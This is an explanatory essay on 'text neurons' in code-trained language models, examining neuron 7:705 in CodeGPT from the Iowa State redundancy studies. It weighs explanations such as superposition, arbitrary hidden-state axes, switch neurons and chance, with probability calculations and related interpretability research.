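# Neurons that respond to several token classes: shared property or noise?

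## What is a text neuron, and who reported one?

A text neuron is a single neuron in a language model of code that responds most strongly to word-like pieces of code from several syntactic classes, such as variable names, keywords and quoted strings. The name comes from *Interpreting Pretrained Source-code Models using Neuron Redundancy Analyses* (2023), in which Sharma, Hu and two colleagues at Iowa State University used it for two neurons. They were trying to match individual neurons to individual classes, but some neurons responded to more than one class. They suggested that the two text neurons respond to something the classes have in common, but acknowledged that the pattern might be noise.

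The same puzzle comes up whenever researchers study a network one neuron at a time. When the words that activate a neuron cut across known categories, the neuron may track a real category that nobody has labeled, it may respond to several unrelated properties, or the list of words may be an accident of the sample. A short word list looks much the same in all three cases, which makes neuron 705 in layer 7 of a model called CodeGPT a useful case to follow in detail.

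### Tokens, layers and two meanings of "neuron"

A program consists of tokens, the smallest pieces that have a role in the programming language. In the Python line `if severity == "high": count = 3`, the word `if` is a keyword, `severity` and `count` are names that the programmer chose, `"high"` is a string and `3` is a number. The remaining tokens are operators and punctuation. These categories are called token classes, written here as KEYWORD, NAME, STRING and NUMBER. A token's class depends on more than its spelling. For example, `severity` is a NAME in this line but would be a STRING inside quotation marks.

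The models in the study are small transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer represents each token as a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. An embedding step produces the initial vector, and twelve layers then revise it in turn. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block (also called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately.

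Researchers use the word "neuron" for two things in such a network. A hidden-state neuron is one coordinate of the vector that the model holds for a token after a given layer. An MLP neuron is a unit inside the feed-forward block that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the result. In both cases, the neuron's activation is its value for a particular token.

Sharma and colleagues describe their neurons only loosely, as values in a model's "latent representations", but the totals show that they are hidden-state neurons. The study counts 9,984 neurons in every model, which is 13 × 768, or one vector of 768 values from the embedding step and one from each of the twelve layers. Partial counts in the second version of the study fit this, with 768 neurons for layer 0 alone and 2,304 for layers 0 to 2. Feed-forward blocks in models of this size usually have 3,072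 units each, which would give 36,864 neurons across twelve layers. Neuron 705 in layer 7, or 7:705 for short, is the coordinate with index 705 in the vector that CodeGPT holds for a token after its seventh layer.

The distinction matters because most research on neurons with several unrelated meanings concerns MLP neurons. With the usual nonlinear functions, an MLP neuron's activation rarely falls far below zero, so the neuron is roughly either on or off. A hidden-state neuron can take large positive or negative values, and its value accumulates contributions from all the layers below. Findings about one kind may therefore not apply to the other.

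Each model has almost ten thousand neurons, so researchers need a way to choose which ones to examine. They often use a probing classifier, or probe, which is a simple classifier trained to predict a label, such as the token class, from a model's activations. If the probe does well on new tokens, the activations carry information about the class. Sharma and colleagues used a linear probe and Linguistic Correlation Analysis (LCA), a method that ranks neurons for a class by the absolute value of their weights in the probe.

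### The Python study of 2023

The first version, from May 2023, was mainly about redundancy. The authors found that they could discard more than 95 per cent of the neurons before a probe lost accuracy. The named neurons are a by-product, covered in one table, one figure and a few paragraphs.

For the token task, the group used four models. CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXCoder are encoders, so a token's vector can depend on the code both before and after it. CodeGPT-adapted predicts each token from the ones before it. Its developers started from GPT-2, which was trained on ordinary language, and continued training it on Python code.

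The code came from an existing Python dataset, and Python's lexical scanner labelled each token with its class. The first attempt used 44 classes, but many were trivial. An equals sign, for example, always has the same class, so a probe can memorise it. The authors kept only the four classes whose members are ambiguous: NAME, KEYWORD, STRING and NUMBER. They took the training examples from web-development code and the test examples from machine-learning code, and removed tokens that occurred in both. These changes left 20,004 training examples and raised the probe's selectivity, its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on random ones, from 0.22 to 0.68 for CodeBERT.

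They used that dataset to rank the neurons for each class by LCA. They then passed the activations of some high-ranking neurons to NeuroX, a toolkit that can list a neuron's top words or colour the tokens of a code snippet by how active the neuron is on them. The published top-token lists have five words each and omit the activation values, the surrounding code, the class for which LCA picked the neuron, and the neuron's rank.

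Python's scanner treats `image_ext` as a single token, but the model's own tokenizer may well split it into several pieces, each with its own vector. The paper also does not explain how the authors merged these pieces into one activation per code token. The method could matter for a quoted string, because one of the pieces may be little more than a quotation mark.

The table below gathers the neurons that the two versions list with their top words. The quotation marks are part of the tokens.

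| Neuron | Model | Top five words | The authors' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Python, 2023** | | | |
| 7:705 | CodeGPT-adapted | optional, tuple, image_ext, except, 'severity' | text neuron, or noise |
| 8:389 | GraphCodeBERT | break, 'r', "r", 'a', 'wb' | text neuron, or a misclassified "break", or more than one class |
| 1:256 | UniXCoder | 200, 201, 100, print, 111 | number neuron; "print" may be a second class or noise |
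| 0:217 | CodeBERT | 'vlat', 'filename', 'pm_lat', 'flag_entr_ics', 'FlagMetals' | string neuron |
| **Java, 2024** | | | |
| 5:305 | CodeGPT-Java | identity, break, interval, unit, class | superposition, or text neuron |
| 5:519 | CodeGPT-Python | 79, 104, 78, 118, 99 | number neuron |
| 5:246 | GraphCodeBERT | boolean, CUSTOM, static, "default", "gzip" | none given |
| 12:654 | RoBERTa | protected, private, 64, 'o', '0' | none given |
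| 0:625 | UniXCoder | END, byte, R, range, U | none given |

Neuron 705 has the most varied of the Python lists. Under the study's definitions, `optional`, `tuple` and `image_ext` are NAMEs, `except` is a KEYWORD (it introduces error-handling code) and `'severity'` is a STRING. The authors describe the five as "similar to each other" but don't say in what respect. Presumably they mean that all five look like words rather than numbers, which would explain the name they chose.

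They offer two reasons for taking the idea seriously. First, CodeGPT-adapted started from GPT-2, so it had learned from ordinary language before code, and a unit for "text in general" could be left over from that stage. Second, layer 7 is one of the higher layers, which tend to hold more abstract patterns than lower layers, according to earlier studies of language models. But they concede that the result "could also be due to noise in the network".

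Neither reason is specific to neuron 705. CodeGPT's start from GPT-2 applies equally to the model's other 9,983 neurons, and the height of layer 7 applies equally to the other 767 neurons in that layer. At best, the two reasons make it more plausible that some neuron of this kind exists in the upper half of CodeGPT, and the only evidence that it is neuron 705 is five words.

Another result in the same paper makes the role of neuron 705 harder to determine. A search for the smallest set of neurons that still lets a probe tell the four token classes apart found that nine, from layers 0 and 1, were enough for CodeGPT-adapted. The probe reached 87 per cent accuracy with those nine, against 83.58 per cent with all 9,984. A probe can therefore identify the token class from the lowest layers, without layer 7. This is compatible with the text-neuron reading, in which 705 tracks something other than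 class. It is equally compatible with 705 having picked up some probe weight without mattering much.

The second text neuron, 8:389 in GraphCodeBERT, looks like a weaker example. Four of its five words are strings, and all four are codes that Python programmers pass to the `open` function to set how a file is used: `'r'` for reading (which appears twice, with different quotation marks), `'a'` for appending and `'wb'` for writing binary data. A neuron for file modes, or just for very short strings, would produce nearly the same list. Only `break` is evidence that the neuron responds to anything broader, and the authors acknowledge that it may be a mistake.

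A snippet display in the first version shows the opposite problem, neurons that miss tokens from their own class. The authors treat neuron 5:365 in CodeBERT as a name neuron because it responds to NAME tokens, yet it doesn't respond to the NAME tokens `bbox`, `label` and `np` in the same snippet. Neuron 2:116 responds to some NUMBER and KEYWORD tokens but not to the numbers 0 and 1. The authors' explanation is that several neurons may jointly cover one class. If so, a neuron can miss much of the class it is named after, and its responses to a few words from another class are less surprising than they would be if it covered its own class completely.

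### The Java version of 2024

In February 2024 the group posted a second version with a new title, *Redundancy and Concept Analysis for Code-trained Language Models*, and Sharma and colleagues published it later that year in the workshop proceedings of ASE, a conference on automated software engineering. This version switched to Java and covered seven models: BERT and RoBERTa, both trained only on English text, the three code encoders from before, and two CodeGPT models, one for Python and one for Java. The number of classes rose to six, with IDENTIFIER replacing NAME and the addition of MODIFIER (`static`, `private`) and TYPE (`int`, `boolean`). The filtered training set had 12,000 examples. The method for picking neurons and displaying their words stayed the same.

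Neuron 705 does not appear in this version, even though a Python CodeGPT is among the models. The example of a text neuron is instead 5:305 in CodeGPT-Java, whose top words are `identity`, `break`, `interval`, `unit` and `class`. Of these, `break` and `class` are Java keywords, and the other three are identifiers.

The explanation changed more. The second version uses terms from a 2023 study of MLP neurons in language models by Wes Gurnee and colleagues. A monosemantic neuron corresponds to one feature of the input, and a polysemantic neuron responds to many seemingly unrelated features. Superposition occurs when a model has more features to store than it has neurons and represents several of them in the same few dimensions. Sharma and colleagues write that neuron 305 could indicate superposition or be a monosemantic text neuron "that learns a higher-level concept".

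The alternative to a shared property changed from noise in 2023 to a set of unrelated properties in 2024. The evidence for neuron 305 is again a list of five words, which doesn't rule out noise, even though noise is no longer among the options. The two arguments for 705 don't apply to 305. Layer 5 is in the lower half of a twelve-layer network, and the paper's table of models lists Java code as CodeGPT-Java's only training data. If that entry is complete, the neuron cannot have acquired a concept of "text" from ordinary English.

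The second version also shows two neurons' activations on code snippets, with positive activations in blue and negative ones in red. Neuron 7:717 in CodeBERT responds mostly to strings but also to a parenthesis, and for this neuron the authors consider both polysemanticity and noise as possible explanations. They had removed parentheses, among other tokens, from the probe's data, so the probe that selected 7:717 never had to separate strings from parentheses, and its ranking could not have revealed the overlap.

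Neuron 0:47 in CodeBERT has positive activations for numbers and negative ones for identifiers. The authors call it polysemantic, meaning responsible for several concepts. "Switch neuron" is a more exact name, because a single quantity that is high for one class and low for the other could also produce this pattern. A list of top words would be a poor way to find such a neuron, because if the list ranks tokens by positive activation, only the numbers appear and 0:47 looks like a plain number neuron.

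It is hard to tell how seriously the authors meant the new vocabulary. They say they isolated "clean examples" of monosemanticity, polysemanticity and superposition, but in an earlier section they explain that they will not discuss these concepts in detail, because confirming them is either not feasible or would take further experiments. The earlier statement fits the evidence better.

The two tables also raise a doubt about the label "text neuron". Seven of the nine lists contain words from more than one class, and only 0:217 and 5:519 are pure. The authors picked these neurons as illustrations, so this proportion doesn't show how common mixed lists are in general. Still, mixed lists were clearly not unusual, and the paper calls only three of the seven neurons with mixed lists "text neurons". Neuron 5:246 in GraphCodeBERT seems to qualify as well as any of those three, with five word-like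 tokens from four classes, but the paper does not comment on it.

### Has anyone retested these neurons?

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have re-examined neuron 705, or any of the other named neurons, with new data or another method.

The two most likely places are master's theses that members of the group submitted at Iowa State in 2024. Hu's *Redundancy and concept analysis for code models on the token tagging task* (2024) covers the same seven models as the Java version. Its abstract reports neurons that respond to "higher-level 'text' properties" but doesn't mention a repeat test, and the university has embargoed the thesis until 15 October 2026. The abstract of Sharma's *Analyzing redundancy in code-trained language models* (2024) describes the redundancy results, a further task from high-performance computing and a pipeline for transfer learning, but doesn't mention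 text neurons.

The claim has become firmer from one summary to the next without new support. Both versions of the paper list text neurons among their findings in the abstract but mention doubts only in the body, and the abstract of Hu's thesis mentions none. Someone who read only the abstracts would think text neurons were an established result.

Later work on neurons in code models has mostly looked for neurons specific to one programming language, which have little to do with neurons that respond to names, keywords and strings alike. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) finds language-specific neurons in Llama 3.1 for most languages, but not for Java or C#, which overlap too much with the others. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) also searches for language-specific neurons, and for layers that represent code independently of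 the language.

The Iowa State group moved away from single neurons. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) took the whole vector for each token and sorted the vectors into 350 clusters by similarity, so that the groups would come from the model instead of from a list of classes fixed in advance. They used 30,000 code snippets and three models: CodeBERT, UniXCoder and the newer DeepSeekCoder-V2-Lite. Most clusters were syntactically uniform. In CodeBERT before fine-tuning, 328 of the 350 had a single syntactic label for at least 90 per cent of their tokens. The paper also describes "compositional" clusters, which mix things like control flow, error handling and identifiers without matching any one label.

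These mixed clusters are the nearest thing in the later work to a text neuron, and they show that groupings across classes do occur in such models. They provide little evidence about neuron 705, however. The clustering puts every token in exactly one group, so a broad property like "looks like a word" could be spread across hundreds of clusters without forming one of its own. The clustering also excluded any token that occurred more than 15,000 times, to keep items such as `int` and the semicolon from dominating the clusters, and this probably removed many common keywords too. CodeGPT, the model that contains neuron 705, was not among the three models examined.

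## Why might one neuron respond to several classes?

Together, the two versions of the Iowa State study consider three explanations for a text neuron: an abstract property such as "text", noise, and a mixture of unrelated features. At least three others could also account for the same five words. The neuron may respond to a superficial property such as word length, its axis may lie at an arbitrary angle to the features the model uses, or it may separate one class from another. The six explanations make different predictions about code that the authors didn't test.

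### Beyond a common property or noise

An abstract property such as "this token is a word" could produce the list for neuron 705, because names, keywords and strings all contain words. The shared property might also have no ordinary name, so being unable to name it doesn't rule this explanation out. If the pattern is noise, different words would top the list in another sample of code.

The common property could also be much more superficial than "text". The five words listed for 705 (`optional`, `tuple`, `image_ext`, `except` and `'severity'`) are all in lower case and at least five letters long, so a neuron that tracked length alone might produce the same list. The property could also be frequency in the training data, or a leading space, because GPT-2's tokenizer distinguishes a word with a space before it from the same word without one. Such a neuron would still respond to a shared property,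 but it wouldn't have learned the "higher-level concept" that the authors had in mind. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises a related worry that the inputs that activate polysemantic neurons may share a word form.

Alternatively, the words may have nothing relevant in common. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces this idea to a 2016 paper that used the term "multifaceted" for neurons that fire for many types of feature. Whether the features are unrelated is partly the observer's judgement. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, describe an image-classifier neuron that responds to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Clock faces and combination locks both have round dials, but the birds have no obvious connection to them. A neuron can respond to unrelated features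 because the model has too few dimensions for its features (superposition), or because the neuron's axis doesn't line up with features that the model keeps perfectly separate.

The remaining explanation is that the neuron acts as a switch. Suppose a neuron is strongly negative for numbers and mildly positive for everything else. It would respond most strongly to numbers, but its most positive tokens would be a mix of names, keywords and strings, with no numbers among them. The list for 705 looks like this.

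The 2023 framing of the question as a choice between a common property and noise leaves out four of the six explanations: a surface property, superposition, an arbitrary choice of axes and a switch. The explanations partly overlap, since superposition and an arbitrary choice of axes can each produce neurons that behave like switches.

### Storing more features than there are dimensions

Researchers often describe a model's vectors in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the model represents. In the simplest picture, each feature has its own direction, and a token's vector is the sum of its features' directions, each scaled by the feature's strength. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other. If a model represents more features than that, some of their directions have to overlap.

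In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to find out when this happens. Each network compressed a list of feature values, x, into a shorter vector, h = Wx, and then estimated x from h as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The columns of W are the feature directions, b is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

With five features and only two dimensions, the network stored more features as sparsity increased. Sparsity is the fraction of inputs in which a given feature is absent. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. A version of the network without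 the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

An example with three features in two dimensions shows how superposition affects individual neurons. Suppose the features are "error handling", "number" and "image file", with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each neuron is one axis of the space, so its response to a feature is the coordinate of the feature's direction along that axis.

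| Feature present | Direction | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| error handling | 60° | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| number | 180° | −1 | 0 |
| image file | 300° | 0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds equally to error handling and image files. Its top-token list might contain `except` and `image_ext`, a keyword and a name, although the model treats the two features as unrelated. Neuron 2 looks like a switch between the same two features. Rotating the triangle would change both patterns. With "error handling" at 0 degrees, for example, neuron 1's responses would be 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and it would look like a clean detector for error handling.

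Later layers can still tell the features apart. They can score a feature by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching coordinate of that feature's direction and adding the products. If only error handling is present, the scores for the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same triangle to show that recovery is exact for any single feature at any strength. But if error handling and image file are both present at full strength, the vector is (1, 0) and each scores only 0.5. If all three features are present at full strength, their directions cancel out, and the vector is the same as when none is present.

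Superposition therefore works well only when features rarely coincide. Token classes never do, because each token belongs to exactly one class. But a model with 768 dimensions has enough space for four or six classes, so any shortage must come from the many other features it represents, such as what a variable is for or which library the code uses. If superposition explains neuron 705, the neuron probably responds to a few narrow features of this kind, and should be active for some keywords and some strings but not for keywords or strings in general.

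Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear what to generalize from their toy models to real networks. The features in the toy models are independent of each other and known in advance, while in a trained language model researchers have to guess what the features are.

### Mixed neurons without a shortage of dimensions

Polysemantic neurons can form even when a network has enough neurons for all its features, so superposition is not their only cause. Lecomte and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Incidental polysemanticity*, using a similar toy network with more neurons than features.

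One explanation starts with a network's random initial weights. By chance, each feature is slightly more correlated with one neuron than with the others, and training amplifies this correlation. If training also favours sparse activations, that neuron tends to end up representing the feature alone. But two features may both start out most correlated with the same neuron, which may then come to represent both. With m neurons, the probability that any given pair of features starts with such a collision is 1/m. Since n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the expected number of collisions is about n²/2m, or about six for 100 features and 768 neurons. Collisions become rare only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features, so preventing them by widening the network would require far more neurons than features.

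If two features in the toy network collide on a neuron and push it in the same direction, they interfere, and the neuron stops representing at least one of them. If they push it in opposite directions, the ReLU at the output removes the interference, and the neuron keeps representing both. The number of polysemantic neurons in the experiments matched this account. All of these neurons have one feature on the positive side and one on the negative side, so they behave as switch neurons. The toy model offers no direct evidence that a neuron can have several unrelated classes among its most positive tokens.

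One commenter on the post objected that the network is trained on only one feature at a time, and predicted far fewer polysemantic neurons if features could occur together. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together. The assumption that features occur one at a time holds exactly for token classes. A more serious limitation here is that the experiments penalize activations to make them sparse. They acknowledge that such penalties are uncommon in practice, although the abstract of their later workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), lists noise inside the network as another possible cause. The penalty also makes individual neurons special in a way that the coordinates of a hidden state may not be.

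Some evidence from larger models suggests that extra width alone does little to make neurons interpretable. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) measured the interpretability of 100 neurons with an automated test in which random guessing scores 0.5. An ordinary model scored 0.565, and a model with layers 32 times as wide scored only 0.667. Restricting the wide model to its strongest activations raised the score to 0.866. This result fits with incidental polysemanticity, but features might still outnumber neurons even in the wide model.

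For a single neuron in a trained model, the distinction between the two accounts may not matter much. Both predict that the neuron responds to several unrelated features, and Lecomte and colleagues leave open whether anyone could tell them apart without knowing how training went.

### The same features seen from different axes

A neuron can also look mixed when the model has plenty of dimensions and keeps its features at right angles. Suppose there are two neurons and two features, STRING and KEYWORD. If each feature lies along one neuron's axis, STRING has the vector (1, 0), KEYWORD has (0, 1), and both neurons are easy to interpret. If both features are rotated by 45 degrees while the neurons stay fixed, the features are still at right angles, but each neuron's activation depends on both of them.

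| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| STRING | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| KEYWORD | −0.71 | 0.71 |

Neuron 2 now responds equally to strings and keywords, and someone who inspected it would look for a property they share. Neuron 1 looks like a switch between them. Neither impression is evidence of how the model relates the two classes, because the features are as separate as before. Multiplying each neuron's value by 0.71 and adding the results gives 1 for a string and 0 for a keyword. At 45 degrees, or any other angle that isn't a multiple of 90, one neuron has the same sign for both features and the other has opposite signs.

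Shi and colleagues use the rotation as an example of polysemantic neurons without superposition, since the two directions don't overlap and no information is lost. The mixtures become more complicated with more dimensions. Solinsky and Pakhomov start with three features, "noun", "singular" and "animal", on separate axes. After a general change of coordinates, which may stretch the space as well as turn it, the first neuron responds positively to all three, with values of 0.5, 1.5 and 6.

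In a space of 768 dimensions, a feature that points in a random direction contributes about 1/√768, or 3.6 per cent, of its strength to each neuron, so every neuron receives a small share of almost every feature. The words at the top of a neuron's list are those for which many of these small shares happen to add up, so we should expect words from several classes.

Whether this can happen depends on what the network does with the coordinates. In a feed-forward block, a nonlinear function acts on each MLP neuron separately, so the choice of axes matters. If a ReLU acted on the two neurons in the table, the vector for a keyword would change from (−0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71). The calculation meant to detect strings would then give 0.5 for a keyword instead of 0. Aligning features with MLP neurons avoids this error, so training may favor it. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports experiments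 that support this. Changing the nonlinear function to single out different directions made the activations cluster around those directions instead of the neurons.

The layers of a transformer read from the hidden state and write to it through linear maps. One could rotate the hidden state and adjust these maps to compensate, and the model would produce the same output with different hidden-state neurons. Axes that the architecture singles out are called a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues list transformer MLPs as having a privileged basis and the hidden state, which they call the residual stream, as lacking one. They typically reserve the word "neuron" for the privileged case, so by their usage 705 isn't a neuron. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) goes further, saying that calling such coordinates neurons "has no meaning".

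A privileged basis doesn't guarantee that each neuron responds to only one kind of input, though. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) examined 50 random MLP neurons in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found that they typically activated in several unrelated contexts.

### Are the axes of a hidden state really arbitrary?

In practice, the axes of a hidden state are somewhat special. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, started from the discovery that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times as large as any other. That shouldn't happen if features point in random directions, because their contributions would spread over all the coordinates. In a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters, they found such outliers in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates.

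They also used a more general test based on kurtosis, which measures how many extreme values a distribution has. If the axes were arbitrary, the coordinates of a token's vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured values were far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 after the vectors were randomly rotated.

The model doesn't seem to need these special axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained models with a fixed random rotation between the hidden state and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, although the kurtosis of their hidden states was close to 3. The researchers ruled out two other causes and provisionally attributed the special axes to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales each weight's update separately and so treats the existing axes differently from other directions.

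Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested that explanation by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, a simpler algorithm with no preferred axes. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. *S2D* (2026), a paper about compressing models, reviews these and other results and concludes that the outliers are mostly by-products of training, with no necessary function.

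Outliers show that some coordinates differ from the others in scale, but not that those coordinates have a meaning. They may also make neurons look more polysemantic than they are. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30 per cent of neurons in GPT-2 with the highest activations for each class in a dataset. For a set of film reviews with two classes, the selections overlapped by more than 60 per cent, which the paper interprets as a high degree of polysemanticity. But a coordinate that is large for any text would be in both selections even if it represented nothing about either class.

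Studies that looked at meaning found that the original axes had little advantage. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that these axes were no more interpretable than random directions. In Claude 3 Sonnet, none of the axes correlated strongly with the features that *Scaling Monosemanticity* extracted by other means.

Using a more sensitive test, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) did find a difference between the original axes and randomly rotated ones. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, they compared 12 language models, including the smallest GPT-2, which has the same width and number of layers as CodeGPT. For each neuron in one model, they found the most correlated neuron in another and checked the match on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a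 random rotation, a small difference that appeared in all 12 pairs of models. The paper calls the axes "partially canonical" because they also matched human brain responses and known linguistic features slightly better than random axes did, but fell well short of the best possible rotation.

The paper also points out that a neuron can respond to several things and still prefer some of them more strongly than a random mixture would. Neuron 705 could be such a case. But random axes achieved more than nine-tenths of the correlation between models, so agreement between models would be weak evidence about any particular neuron.

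In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) found even less agreement between models in the middle layers. He trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting point. After he aligned two of them by the directions they use to predict words, the coordinate systems of their internal concepts were about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated ones. He also built 13 different rotations into models before training, and the choice of rotation did not affect their quality. In his models, the predicted word first ranked highest at layer 9 on average, and the choice of axes is free in the layers before that. If CodeGPT works similarly, layer 7 is in the part of the network where the axes are least constrained.

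These results suggest that an arbitrary choice of axes may well explain why neuron 705 responds to several classes. This is probably the explanation to assume until someone shows that 705 behaves differently from random directions in the same layer. The same assumption would be much harder to justify for MLP neurons.

### What each explanation predicts

New data alone can't separate all six explanations. It would reveal noise, but a trained model's axes are fixed, so a pattern caused by misaligned axes would reappear in any similar dataset. Detecting misaligned axes requires a comparison with random directions or a second model trained from new random weights. A second model that also started from GPT-2 would probably inherit its axes.

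In the table, "unseen class" means a class that wasn't used to choose the neuron, such as comments, which consist mostly of ordinary words, or operators, which don't. One example of a change of surface form is shortening `severity` to `sv` throughout a program, which changes the token's spelling but not its class or role. Superposition and incidental polysemanticity share a row because they predict the same thing for one neuron.

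| Explanation | Unseen class | New dataset | Change of surface form |
|---|---|---|---|
| One abstract property | Responds if the tokens have the property: yes for words in comments, no for operators | New words of the same kind, from the same classes | Little change as long as the property remains |
| One surface property | Responds to any token with the right form, whatever its class | The same form at the top, though the mix of classes may shift | Response changes with the form |
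| Superposition of unrelated features | Responds to scattered tokens that happen to have one of its features | The same features return in different proportions, perhaps with new ones | Changes only for features that depend on form |
| Arbitrary choice of axes | Some response, but not one that the known classes would predict | Same pattern in the same model, a different one in a model trained from scratch | Small shifts in no consistent direction |
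| Switch between two classes | Depends on which of the two classes the tokens resemble | Same contrast, visible only if the most negative tokens are included | No change unless the token's class changes |
| Noise | No consistent response | The pattern disappears | No consistent effect |

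## How often would chance produce the same list of words?

Noise is the easiest of the six explanations to quantify. It assumes that a neuron has nothing to do with token classes and that its top five words are in effect a random draw from the dataset. Some of these random lists will still look like a text neuron's list, and a short calculation shows how many.

### Five words drawn at random

If the four Python classes are equally common and the five draws are independent, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 equally likely sequences of classes. Four of them contain only one class. Another 180 contain exactly two, because there are six pairs of classes and each pair allows 2⁵ − 2 = 30 sequences that use both. The other 840 (82 per cent of the total) contain three or four classes. In 64 sequences (6.25 per cent), at least four of the five words share a class.

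For the six Java classes, the same count starts from 6⁵ = 7,776 sequences. The table also gives how many of a model's 9,984 neurons should have each kind of list by chance.

| Classes in the list | Python, 4 classes | Neurons | Java, 6 classes | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five words from one class | 0.4% | 39 | 0.08% | 8 |
| At least four words from one class | 6.25% | 624 | 2.0% | 200 |
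| One or two classes | 18.0% | 1,794 | 5.9% | 585 |
| Three or more classes | 82.0% | 8,190 | 94.1% | 9,399 |

The list for neuron 705, with three names, a keyword and a string, is therefore the kind that chance usually produces, though the absence of numbers makes it a little less ordinary. Names, keywords and strings all appear without numbers in 150 of the 1,024 sequences, so chance alone would give CodeGPT about 1,460 neurons with such a list.

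The other Python lists are less likely to be accidents, so by this measure the evidence is weakest for the neuron with the most interesting interpretation. GraphCodeBERT's 8:389 and UniXCoder's 1:256 each have four words from one class, which chance would produce in about 624 neurons per model. CodeBERT's string neuron, 0:217, has a pure list, and chance would produce only about 39 of those.

The list for neuron 5:305 in CodeGPT-Java has words from two classes. Chance would produce this mixture less often than the one in 705, but still in 585 neurons per model, or about 4,100 across the seven models. It would produce a pure list, like that of the number neuron 5:519, in only about eight neurons per model.

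Counting classes ignores similarities within a class, though. The four strings for 8:389 are all codes for opening files, which would hardly ever happen by chance, and the four numbers for 1:256 all have three digits. These details suggest that the two lists are not pure chance, but they are better evidence for a narrow property than for a broad one like "text". The five words for 705 have nothing so specific in common.

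### What the calculation leaves out

The five draws are probably not independent. If similar tokens have similar vectors, tokens similar to one with a high activation will tend to be in the list too. If the five words came from only two clusters, each belonging to a single class, a pure list would turn up by chance one time in four instead of one in 256. The calculated probabilities are therefore likely to be too low for pure lists and too high for mixed ones.

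The probe's ranking had already narrowed the pool of 9,984 neurons, so Sharma and colleagues' selection was not random either. If they inspected 200 neurons in a model, for example, chance would produce fewer than one pure list and about 12 lists with at least four words from one class. The ranking should also have favoured neurons with a real link to a class, which makes the pure lists less surprising, but the list for neuron 705 was still mixed.

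The assumption that the classes are equal in size seems sound. The sizes of the Python training, development and test sets are all divisible by four, and those of the Java sets by six. Results from probes trained on random labels give some further support. In the second version of their paper, Sharma and colleagues report that these probes were 15 and 16 per cent accurate on the filtered Java data, close to the 17 per cent expected from guessing among six equal classes. The probes could have scored higher if one class had been much larger than the others.

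But equal numbers of tokens don't imply equal numbers of different words. Python has only about 35 keywords, while programmers can invent any number of names. None of the published lists repeats a token, so they may rank each distinct word once. If they do, and one distinct word in 100 is a keyword, about 5 per cent of random lists would contain a keyword. That would make `except` more informative than the simple calculation suggests, although about 490 neurons per model would still have a keyword in their list by chance.

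### An earlier warning from BERT

A list can also be far from random and still mislead. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which studied hidden-state neurons in BERT's final layer. They ran 624,712 sentences through the model, taken from Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text and a collection of online novels. For each collection, they looked at the sentences with the highest activations.

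Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 was most active for those about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, the sentences that activated it most reported events and began with a date. In the novels, the sentences that activated it most described characters taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Any one of these lists would have supported a confident label, but the three labels have nothing obvious in common.

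The researchers then labelled sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set came from a neuron, a random direction in the vector space or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets from neurons and in 14 per cent of the random draws, so they were not just seeing patterns in noise. But they also found patterns in 82 per cent of the sets from random directions, so sets from neurons were no more likely to show a pattern than sets from random directions. Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

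Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the datasets. Each occupied its own region of BERT's vector space, so the sentences that lie furthest along one direction can differ greatly between datasets. Similar sentences also lie close together, and the chance calculation ignores this dependence. Annotators contributed to the illusion too. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 patterns in 25 directions.

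Unusual sentences can also dominate many lists at once. On the Quora data, the most distant 1 per cent of sentences filled 48 per cent of all top-ten places, although the illusion persisted after the researchers removed them. It would be worth checking whether `image_ext` or `'severity'` also appears at the top of the lists for many other neurons in layer 7. If so, their place in the list for 705 would reflect those tokens more than the neuron.

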